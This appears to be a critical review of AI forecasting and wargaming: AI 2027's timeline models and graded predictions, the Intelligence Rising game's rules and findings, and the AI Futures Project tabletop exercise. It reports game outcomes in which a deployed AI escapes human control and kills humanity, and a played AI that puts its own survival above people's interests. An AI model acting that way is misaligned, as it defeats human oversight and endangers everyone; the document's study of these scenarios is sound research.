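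The dates come from two models. The first forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the programming work of its best engineer, faster and more cheaply. It uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest coding tasks that an AI can complete reliably. This time, called the time horizon, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The model extends the trend, then adds time to account for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real work.

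The forecast depends heavily on whether the doublings get faster. Suppose that AI can do one-hour tasks today and that a superhuman coder must handle tasks lasting a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one, it takes about 27 months. But in that case even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so the curve reaches tasks of unlimited length by then.

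The second model covers the progress from superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each stage, the team estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then divided by the speed-up from AI. For example, a stage that would take people four years takes about five months if AI makes them ten times faster. In the story, this progress takes from March to December 2027.

### How AI 2027 has fared so far

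*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) finds that events were about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own team at the AI Futures Project, is less favorable and puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. Part of the difference comes from what each grader counted. Agents that could shop and write code existed by autumn 2025, as predicted, but it is harder to predict a specific number correctly than to predict that such agents will exist.

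AI 2027's least accurate numerical prediction was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. The financial predictions were closer. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, although its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but its authors later put the real gap at two months at most.

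The 65% figure depends on how the team averaged. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In July 2026, after more data came in, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the 65% figure to about 75% in a note added to their grading.

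By August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. The team was pleased with the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", but the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", did badly. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI companies or made getting chips a national priority. They had predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind American ones, but a benchmark comparison put the gap at roughly four. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than OpenBrain was at that point in the scenario. Their biggest error was about public attention, because the survey they had chosen showed no increase in worry about AI. They now wonder whether they picked the wrong survey.

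The team uses these scores to adjust the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, the climb to superintelligence runs through 2027, from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 49 months, which moves the climb to between late 2027 and mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the scenario is right about everything except speed, and the scores so far provide little evidence for that. The team warned that its forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extended straight-line trends, while its later forecasts depended on AI speeding up its own development.

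Their expected dates first moved later and then earlier. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a system that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. After newspapers reported on the change, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct what they saw as misunderstandings. Coding agents then improved faster than the forecasters had expected. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030.

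The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used this to conclude that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their update depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR said that it would not be surprised by any true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

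### Objections and replies

The timelines model has drawn the most detailed criticism. The blogger titotal attacked its assumptions and objected to people basing life decisions on it. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland answers that such decisions depend on AI's arrival whether or not anyone has a good model. For example, law school costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career, so it makes less sense if AI will soon replace lawyers, and applicants have to guess whether it will. This shows that people need an estimate, but not that this model's estimate is better than an informed guess.

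Lifland did not fully trust the model either. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030 because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes. The team later found that it had drawn one of the graphs in *AI 2027* incorrectly. Coding ability had progressed at 0.66 times the pace predicted in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a corrected version.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team admits two "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. People also disagree strongly about how sharply the trend should bend upwards. So the team added other methods, and its favourite starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers (*u*) and assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially.

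Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2 in August 2026, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a *u* of 20. Getting *u* − 1 from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. This method improves on the old one because it is easier to argue with, but its inputs are still guesses. A METR study had put the speed-up at between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this too low because programmers who liked using AI were less willing to take part. Starting from a *u* of 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods had given him almost the same answer, but he had chosen the parameters for all three, and the team admits that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

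Some of the disagreement came from inside the project. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Alexander acknowledged at publication that several authors expected slower progress than the story shows, and suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo's median forecast moved to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because changing it would have been annoying and because he still thought it the single most likely year.

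A critic at Second Thoughts argued that the team fell much further short on what matters most, the speed-up of AI research, than its 65% average suggests. Its score on that measure was 17%. An author replied that the score was so low mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start, and that the rate of growth had been less of a problem. That is a fair explanation, but it means that the team misjudged the present as well as the future when it published. If the November estimate holds, the actual speed-up is now ahead of the one in the scenario.

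Other readers distrust the form. Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of *AI 2027* felt like science fiction to her and that many people had asked why they should trust it. He answered that a narrative complements ordinary forecasts rather than replaces them. When she said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, he replied that people are often wrong about what is extraordinary, and that the same rule would have led economists two hundred years ago to dismiss the Industrial Revolution. Collier pointed out, and Kokotajlo agreed, that at almost any moment in history it would have been correct to predict that no industrial revolution was coming.

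On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted that so much detail made the story less likely to come true, and said the team had aimed for the most plausible story it could write at that level of detail.

### One path or several

*AI 2027* reached people who do not normally read AI forecasts. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, recommended it as a way to notice important questions, though he added that nobody has a crystal ball. The announcement of *AI 2027* received 697 points on LessWrong, compared with 50 for the account of the Scenario Forecasting Workshop.

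Many of these readers took the story as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027, which was predictable given the title. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the top of the page saying they did not know when superhuman AI would arrive. A single sequence of events dated by month looks like a forecast regardless of the introduction, and the second ending does not help much because the two versions are identical until October 2027.

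The Centre for Future Generations avoided this in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* by publishing several incompatible scenarios, which nobody can mistake for a single prediction. An official can also check how a proposal, such as a new licensing law, would work in each scenario, including those where AI progress disappoints. *AI 2027* allows a more detailed check, but only against one future, so the official may end up with rules for a crisis that never happens.

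A set of scenarios is harder to learn from afterwards, however. If one of five scenarios resembles what happened, the forecasters can say they covered it, and if none does, they can say they never claimed the list was complete. The AI Futures Project could find that events were moving at 75% of the pace in AI 2027 only because it had committed to one path with numbers. A good compromise would be to give each scenario in a set a probability and a few dated figures.

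### Other forecasters over the same period

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies expected slightly too much progress.

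Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The score reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

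Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. Even its revenue figures were too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But his overall judgement rests on the 70 to 90% figure, which the story's own authors calculated. The comparison also favours anyone who expected rapid progress, whatever their method. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that argued for human-level AI by 2027 without telling a month-by-month story. Of the essay's eight major predictions, three were on track, one was clearly wrong and four were unresolved.

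The nearest comparison for *What 2026 looks like* is the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of its 69 forecasts, 33 came true and 13 partly did, for a score of 57% if the partial ones get half credit. By the same method, the essay's 35 graded claims score 67%, and some of them looked three years ahead instead of one. That is impressive, but the essay's claims were easier to get right, because its graders included lines such as "the hype is building", while the report's editors chose predictions that could fail.

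Kokotajlo's record is good evidence that he understands AI, but much weaker evidence that other people would forecast better by writing vignettes. Many of his hits follow from a single belief, that language models would keep improving as companies spent more on them, so his 19 correct claims are far from independent. He took some of his numbers from the trend forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, another researcher, and could have published the same claims as a list. He told Collier that he felt he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. People are still discussing his essay because it turned out well. If twenty people had written detailed histories of the future in 2021, each assuming a different speed of progress, one would probably look prophetic now, and few people would remember the rest.

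A fair test would need many authors. Half could write vignettes before forecasting a set of questions, while the other half spent the same time on the questions alone, and the organisers would score everyone a few years later. Kokotajlo's 2021 challenge to his critics was a step in this direction, since he asked for rival histories from the same year, but it could only have compared one writer with another.

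## Intelligence Rising: the rules and what 43 games showed

AI 2027 describes what every company and government does in a scenario written in advance. In Intelligence Rising, players make decisions for the main actors, and a facilitator determines the results. The designers have run the game dozens of times with different people, so they can look for events that recur.

The game began in July 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to civilisation. Avin, visiting from Cambridge, played through the future of AI with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who worked at the institute. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a short history by Avin's research centre, CSER, the exercise "did not end well".

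Over the next two years, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran free-form games in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. They told players to be realistic but not too cautious. About one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This rule is sensible because leaders who always did the most likely thing would produce a calmer world than the real one.

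More than 30 of these events took place, each with 3 to 70 players. Every game unfolded differently, which made patterns hard to find, and the results depended heavily on the facilitator. The designers responded by writing rules, as the Prussians had. They produced the first structured version in a five-day workshop at the Oxford institute in late summer 2019. The game moved online in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and in-person games resumed in 2022.

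A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has run the game since November 2022. Players include technology workers, government AI policy teams, think-tank staff and students. The charity's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) estimates that about 150 people from 11 clients played in the 18 months to April 2024. Over that period, its charitable activities brought in £8,745 and donations brought in £222,940, about two-thirds of the donations being for a documentary film. The charity has since made a second game, Science 2030, about the next five years of AI in scientific research. It presented the new game with Google DeepMind and a British government research agency at the event described in SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*.

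### The rules

The standard game has four teams, which play the US government, the Chinese government, Google's owner Alphabet, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. Most sessions have 8 to 12 players. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams can now play OpenAI or DeepSeek instead, and that a full game takes four to five hours.

A game has four to six turns, each representing two years and lasting about half an hour. The teams negotiate, then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the moves together and describes the new state of the world.

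*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for new Intelligence Rising players, limits each team to two policy actions a turn, at least one of them public. An action can be almost anything, such as passing a law, blockading a port or hacking a rival. With only two actions, teams have to choose which problems to attend to. A US president who uses one on a trade dispute and the other on getting re-elected has none left for AI that turn.

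Each team also assigns its AI researchers, whom the rules call "talent", to projects, and can keep this research secret. The projects come from a technology tree with two lanes, one for language and understanding the world, the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. On the first level of the language lane, a team that develops a general language model gains a point of talent. It can then build a product that continues a user's text, which adds a point of budget, or an automated propaganda system, which adds a point of influence.

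The fourth and last level contains two forms of radically transformative AI. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals. The other is a wide range of AI services with no single agent behind them. Some earlier inventions create "concerns", such as mass unemployment, that players can try to reduce.

Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. A team wins by getting one of these scores three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn, or by developing radically transformative AI safely. Everyone loses if somebody develops that technology without enough safety work, or if global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero.

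### One turn with dice

Suppose Alphabet starts a turn with six units of talent. It puts three into a new language model, two into a product and one into safety research. In the 2020 version of the game, a project gets one die for each unit of talent. In the later slides, a 5 or 6 is a success, but there is no rule for how many successes an action needs.

If a project needs only one success, a single die succeeds two times in six, or 33% of the time. A roll of three dice fails only if every die fails, which has a probability of (2/3)³, or 8/27, so it succeeds 70% of the time. The chances are much lower if the project needs two successes.

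| Dice | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% |

Under the one-success rule, Alphabet has a 70% chance of getting its language model, 56% of getting its product and 33% of making progress on safety. Its chance of achieving all three is 13%.

Meanwhile China uses its secret action to break into Alphabet's laboratory, and the facilitator gives it three dice. If the theft and the research are independent, there is a 50% chance that Alphabet develops the model and China steals it, a 21% chance that Alphabet develops it and China fails to steal it, and a 30% chance that there is nothing to steal (the total is 101% because of rounding). The facilitator tells the Chinese players privately what they have obtained. Alphabet's players may not find out until the discussion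 afterwards, when the facilitator reveals everything that was hidden.

The number of successes required also determines whether neglecting safety is foolish. If one is enough, moving the third die from the language model to safety lowers Alphabet's chance of progress on the model by 15 percentage points and raises its chance on safety from 33% to 56%, which looks worthwhile. If two are needed, the same move again lowers the chance on the model by 15 points but raises the chance on safety only from zero to 11%, so a sensible player might leave safety out until there was talent to spare. An observer who saw companies ignoring safety in the second case might blame human nature for a choice that follows from the rules.

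When a team deploys radically transformative AI, the facilitator uses a final roll to check whether it is safe, taking account of the safety research done so far. More than one team often deploys it on the last turn. Each then rolls separately, and a single failure means a bad ending for everyone.

Suppose three teams deploy and each has a 70% chance of being safe. The chance that all three are safe is 0.7³, or 34%. If one team waits until its own chance is 90% while the other two go ahead, it rises only to 44%. If all three wait until they reach 90%, it rises to 73%. Most of the benefit of caution therefore requires cooperation, and a team that waits alone also risks losing.

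Rolling separate dice also makes the failures independent. In reality, three companies might all rely on the same safety technique, so their systems would tend to work or fail together. If they always did, the chance of a good ending would be 70% rather than 34%. The danger of several teams deploying at once in the game therefore comes partly from the designers' choice to use separate rolls.

### How the facilitators studied their own game

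The main evidence about how people play comes from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours in all. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the three senior facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, which storylines recurred, which lessons policymakers should hear, and how running the game had changed their own views. All three had helped design the game, and they also co-wrote the study.

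The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, ran an exercise to help the facilitators recall them. He gave each facilitator the notes from their own games, and each listed answers to the three questions alone. They then put all the answers on a shared online board, sorted them into groups and discussed what each group had in common.

Writing the lists separately kept the most confident person from settling the answers before the others had thought about them. But the facilitators had been comparing notes for years, so their three matching answers were not independent. They had filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and about a quarter of the games had a report for the client. At least 15 or so games therefore had neither, and the facilitators had to rely on memories that were sometimes years old.

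People tend to remember a nuclear strike better than a slow agreement between two governments on inspection rules. This matters because the study mostly describes frequencies with words such as "often" and "in quite a few games". A count from the 17 forms, which asked facilitators to rate eleven themes including treaties, military threats and espionage, would have been a useful check.

The players were an unusual group too. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked on developing or governing AI, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on the dangers of AI. Only four were for AI companies. The players were mostly young, educated and well off, and came largely from Europe and North America.

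### Theft, attacks and broken agreements

Theft was among the most common events in the 43 games. Teams stole algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Late in a game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and the research leaders would discover that theft had erased their advantage. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their defences but still lost their secrets. Other teams preferred older methods, such as bribing a rival's employees.

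The rules encourage much of this. Cyber power is one of only four scores, a large enough lead in it wins the game outright, and a team can build it up in secret, which is harder to do with an army. Players who concentrate on hacking may simply be following the victory conditions. It's more interesting that so many victims were surprised. The rules allowed Alphabet to spend an action on security in the second turn, but teams repeatedly spent years of game time on research they had not protected.

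In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the side that was winning. For example, China and Tencent might launch a joint cyberattack on Alphabet after learning that it was close to radically transformative AI. Some attacks were military, and a few games included nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games, competition over chips led China to seize the Taiwanese factories that make the most advanced ones. This slowed AI development without stopping it, and left the world less stable.

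The facilitators think the runner-up will often feel justified in attacking. Unless a treaty guarantees that other countries can keep their own governments and values, they may see a rival's radically transformative AI as the end of their independence. A real government could plausibly attack for that reason, but attacking is also a good move in a game that another team is about to win. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is another's loss. A player who attacks on the last turn also risks only a bad end to the game, while a real president would have to live with the retaliation.

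Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare, and the parties often broke them. In some games, the facilitator tested such a treaty by asking each party privately whether it would comply or cheat. The facilitator also told them how easy cheating would be, based on how much work had gone into checking compliance. Usually at least one team with substantial AI research cheated.

Secretly asking teams whether they will cheat on a treaty may suggest cheating to players who had not considered it, but real governments employ people to consider it. The secret question is probably better for testing whether a treaty is strong enough than for measuring how often countries cheat. Better inspection makes cheating harder in the game, so designers could vary the strength of inspection between sessions and count how many teams still cheat.

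In the most successful games, players tended to recognize the problem early, build trust over years and make treaties with thorough checks. Last-minute negotiations usually failed. That sounds right, and diplomats would probably have guessed it, but the short turns exaggerate how hard it is to negotiate late. Real negotiators are also short of time, but rarely as short as the players, who have half an hour to understand the new situation, negotiate with three other teams and choose their moves for two years.

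### Governments that fall behind

In most of the games, companies moved faster than governments could respond. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data protection while companies were automating large parts of the economy. Global stability typically fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Strong early action on AI safety did not always help, because governments sometimes turned to other things afterward.

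This was one of the patterns the designers built into the game. They say they set it up so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted first, so it is no surprise that governments that waited fell behind. The rules let governments act first, but in the games, players in government rarely did, even when they knew a good deal about AI.

That may be because inventing a regulation is hard. A company player can pick the next box on the technology tree, while a government player has to devise a policy from scratch in a few minutes. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on research into governing advanced AI, which lists policies roughly as the technology tree lists inventions. The study excludes games that used it. Comparing those games with the earlier ones would help show whether players were slow because governing AI is difficult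 or because only the companies had a list of options.

The contrast between the American and Chinese teams has similar problems. The Chinese government and its technology company usually acted as one team, even when the facilitator had presented them as separate. American companies wanted something in return for cooperating with their government and were more likely to deceive it. Players representing China took safety at least as seriously as the American players did, and China's policy was steadier.

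Some of that steadiness comes from the election rule, which has no equivalent for China. Every second turn, the facilitator rolls dice for a US election, taking account of factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier commitments and tended to end badly. But the players decided how the president behaved, and the facilitators found that even American players struggled to switch from portraying one party to portraying the other.

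The facilitators also required extra dice rolls, representing opposition in Congress or in court, when the American government tried to take over a company, but they generally let China nationalise its companies. This is a reasonable judgement about the two political systems, but the games cannot be used as evidence that China would coordinate better, because the facilitators had assumed it.

### Nobody waits

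According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team in the 43 games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all of the games. Players acting as companies often spent much of the session telling governments how much safety mattered, then cut corners at the end.

This is the study's most striking result, because the players were people who might be expected to wait. Many worked on the dangers of AI or were training to, and in almost every game at least one team came to champion safety. Their choice suggests, but does not prove, that a chief executive with shareholders would not wait either.

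But the game gives players strong reasons to deploy. If they have to wait a full turn, the delay is two years, long enough for any rival less than two years behind to catch up, whereas a real company could wait three weeks. Stability has usually been falling too, and after four turns, another two or three at the same rate would bring it to zero and everyone would lose. Players also have to leave eventually, so one who passes up the final roll may never learn how the story would have ended. Curiosity alone would lead many people to roll.

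The result is better evidence about the effect of such incentives than about the people who face them. It suggests that knowing and caring about the danger is not enough to make someone stop when a rival is close and time is short. Applying this to a real company requires a separate argument that its incentives are like those in the game, which they are not if the company could delay for a month and lose little.

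The facilitators report that some teams paused AI development before anyone reached the last level of the tree, and that this often prevented a catastrophe. They add that such caution may be less realistic. Judging by the games, stopping early is easier than stopping at the last moment, because nobody has the winning technology yet.

A useful experiment would change the incentives and keep everything else the same. Half the groups could play with two-year turns and half with three-month turns towards the end. In some sessions, the facilitator could announce that the game would continue after deployment, so that players had to deal with the results. If teams still refused to wait, that would greatly strengthen the case that the rules were not the only cause.

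### The facilitator's hand

A session in Paris shows how events in the game can depend on both the players' choices and the facilitator's judgement. *Beyond human control* (2025), an article in TIME magazine, follows 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers through the game, which Gruetzemacher ran. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher judged that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and told the players so.

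Later, a series of breakthroughs put human-level AI within reach by 2027. No team had assigned anything to safety research that turn, and Gruetzemacher warned that this made an AI catastrophe only a matter of time. The players kept racing, and in 2027 one team deployed a powerful system without being sure it was safe. The system improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity with new nanotechnology.

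It is fair to hold the players responsible for the deployment, especially after such a clear warning. But they did not choose the nanotechnology, or the premise that an escaped system will kill everyone rather than do some lesser harm. According to the article, the rules are built on the belief that powerful AI will arrive soon and is very likely to be dangerous. Players who doubt this can still take part, but they have to play in a world where it is true.

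Gruetzemacher openly hoped that players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". That is a legitimate aim for a lesson, but it is difficult to combine with research, because a facilitator who wants players to feel the danger has a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to decide doubtful cases in favour of the more dangerous outcome. By 2024, the charity had not published its own evaluation of whether players leave with changed beliefs.

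The game's sped-up AI progress is the clearest example of a result that came from the rules. The designers wanted players to come away thinking AI might advance sooner than they had expected. They also had a practical reason: if radically transformative AI arrived within ten years, the countries, companies and alliances in the story would still be familiar.

By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found, "to our chagrin", that the sped-up version had been more accurate than their actual beliefs in 2019 and 2020. They deserve some credit for a technology tree that still looked reasonable four years later. But they had chosen the pace for its effect on players, so its accuracy was largely luck. A designer who is right about how quickly language models improve can still be wrong about whether China will invade Taiwan, so the accurate pace doesn't support the rest of the game.

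The designers were less accurate in predicting which companies would matter. They built the game around large firms and included start-ups only as occasional shocks, but start-ups went on to produce many of the best systems. Microsoft was sometimes a team, mainly because it had invested in OpenAI and the designers assumed the partnership would last.

### What changed the facilitators' minds

Running the games made the three people who ran them much more worried that a race for AI could lead to war between great powers. They also came to think that the countries in a race would need an agreement guaranteeing one another's independence after one of them won. Without it, a country that was behind would have a reason to attack, even if the leader's AI were safe.

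More surprisingly, they grew more accepting of China winning the race, although they are researchers in Britain and America who describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. They decided that losing while keeping their own institutions would be far better than a global catastrophe, especially if an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy.

The argument for that second view is sound if the choice is between losing and catastrophe. But the games add little support for its premise that a Chinese victory would be relatively safe. The players were mostly Western, and they acted out what they thought the Chinese government would do, under rules that made it easier for China to control its companies. The facilitators report that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and they doubt that a confident portrayal is accurate.

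Their increased fear of war has a similar weakness. They wrote the victory conditions, decided what each attack achieved, watched the results and became more alarmed. Some of that alarm may reflect their earlier beliefs, made more vivid by a story. The players also changed over those years. As people learned more about AI risk, games focused more on races and coordination, so even a real rise in conflict between early and late games could be due to who was playing.

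This does not make the exercise circular, because someone can write down several assumptions and not notice what they imply together until a group of strangers acts on them. The link between independence and safety seems to have been discovered this way. A careful team can do everything right technically and still provoke an attack, because its rivals fear its values as well as its mistakes. People who have never played can now judge that argument on its merits.

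The facilitators also came to believe that informing or lobbying powerful people is not enough to change how they develop and govern AI, and that their incentives have to change. This conclusion is in tension with the charity's stated mission, which is to give decision-makers a deeper understanding of the consequences of their choices. Players who understood those consequences still deployed at the end of the game.

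### How far to trust the patterns

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They note that there are few facilitators, who are similar in age, gender and academic background and recruit new ones through their own networks. They acknowledge that designers who run their own game can unintentionally push the story in particular directions. They disclose that facilitators received a fixed fee for games with paying clients, although about half the games were unpaid and facilitators often gave up their fee for the rest.

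One reason they give for taking the patterns seriously anyway is that at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or were training to, which should have made the actions more realistic. These players' expertise helps more with questions such as what an AI company could build next than with how a Chinese minister would respond to an ultimatum, which is outside most AI researchers' experience.

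Another reason is that few actors have much power over AI. Training the most advanced systems takes enormous computing power, so a handful of companies and the governments that regulate them may decide most of what happens. In early free-form games, the designers tried adding other kinds of team, but these had few options and little effect on the outcome. That is some evidence for leaving them out. However, the facilitator decided how much effect each team had, and a facilitator who already believed that small countries or protest movements did not matter would have given them little influence.

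A better argument is that players are free to try anything. The rules do not list the possible policy actions, so players can come up with moves the designers never considered and negotiate with people who want something different. A pattern that recurs among insurers, students and AI researchers is less likely to be peculiar to one group, but it could still come from the facilitator, since one of the same three people facilitated each game.

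The patterns are therefore most useful as a list of things to check. A government considering a treaty to pause AI development, for example, could use them to check whether the country in second place would attack before the treaty took effect, whether inspectors could catch a company working in secret, and whether an American election would undo the treaty. These questions are worth answering however many of the 43 games included such failures. The games give no basis for estimating how likely any of the failures is.

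Comparable evidence is scarce. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that from 2022 officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room to anticipate American and Chinese moves in an AI race, sometimes by role-playing the two sides. The details are classified. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run their own AI games and share the lessons, and they suggest trying the games in other parts of the world. They also want narrower games about specific risks, and longer ones with more actors.

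## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise and its offshoots

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has developed a tabletop exercise with looser rules than Intelligence Rising. Published descriptions mention no scores, technology tree or victory conditions. Players try to do what their government or company would realistically do, and the facilitator decides what happens.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the group has run more than 30 sessions. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. A session takes four hours. It suits 8 to 14 people, so 30 sessions would have had 240 to 420 places in total.

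AI 2027 drew on these sessions. Players now start from a point in that story, and AI improves at the story's pace, so a session that ends much as the story does isn't independent support for either.

### How a session runs

The scenario in the standard session begins in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person. China has stolen it and is running its own copy, and research is speeding up on both sides.

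The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it considers it the last point in the story where its predictions are close to robust. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene before a company has automated its research engineers, and that no company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. After that, it expects governments to consider extreme moves, which are much harder to predict. It makes sense to extrapolate while the trends hold and then let people play the part that depends on choices. But players can't test the assumptions they start from. A player who expects companies to secure their models in time must still play the four-hour game as if they had failed.

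Organisers can change the exercise's start date. In the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, play starts in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee. It matches the leading AI company's best engineers at coding and human experts in a growing range of other work. Players take the parts of the US government, China, the company's executives, its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

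Each round lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months, so players make very few decisions. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, eight months after the standard session begins. At two months a round, the US president has four rounds before then, or three after using the first to find out what the AI can do.

Most sessions end with somebody developing superintelligence. In some, the governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. Cyberattacks happen every time, which is unsurprising because the game opens with a theft. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have escalated to a third world war. The project gives no counts for these outcomes.

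### An afternoon as the AI

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI in one session and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. A dozen people sat around a conference table. The players acting as the US president and his chief of staff sat opposite Adler, and the man on his left represented everyone who works on AI safety. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated.

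Adler began by rolling dice to determine what his character, an AI, valued. The result was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for people whenever the two conflicted. This made it misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its developers intended. It's a good character for this kind of exercise because an AI that turns against people only when its survival is at stake may give the other players little cause for alarm until somebody proposes shutting it down.

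The character became more capable with each round, including at training even more powerful AI systems. Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, and that his plans were probably all worse than what a real one could come up with.

Adler says he gained a sense of what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. Few people have had reason to think through a crisis from that side. The session changed how he thinks about the risk, according to the title of his account, but he can't have been a sceptic beforehand. He already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, and the AI 2027 team thanks him for feedback on the scenario before publication.

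Rolling a die for the AI's values keeps the facilitator and the player from deciding beforehand that the AI will be treacherous, and it gives the people playing the safety team a real question to investigate. But somebody has to set the odds, so the share of sessions with a misaligned AI is not evidence of how likely misalignment is. If four faces of a six-sided die gave the AI goals its makers had not intended, about twenty of thirty sessions would start with a misaligned AI.

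### Two cautious governments

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has played two variants of the exercise. In the first, which resembled a scenario called "Plan A", the US government was far more competent and far more worried about AI than he expects it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

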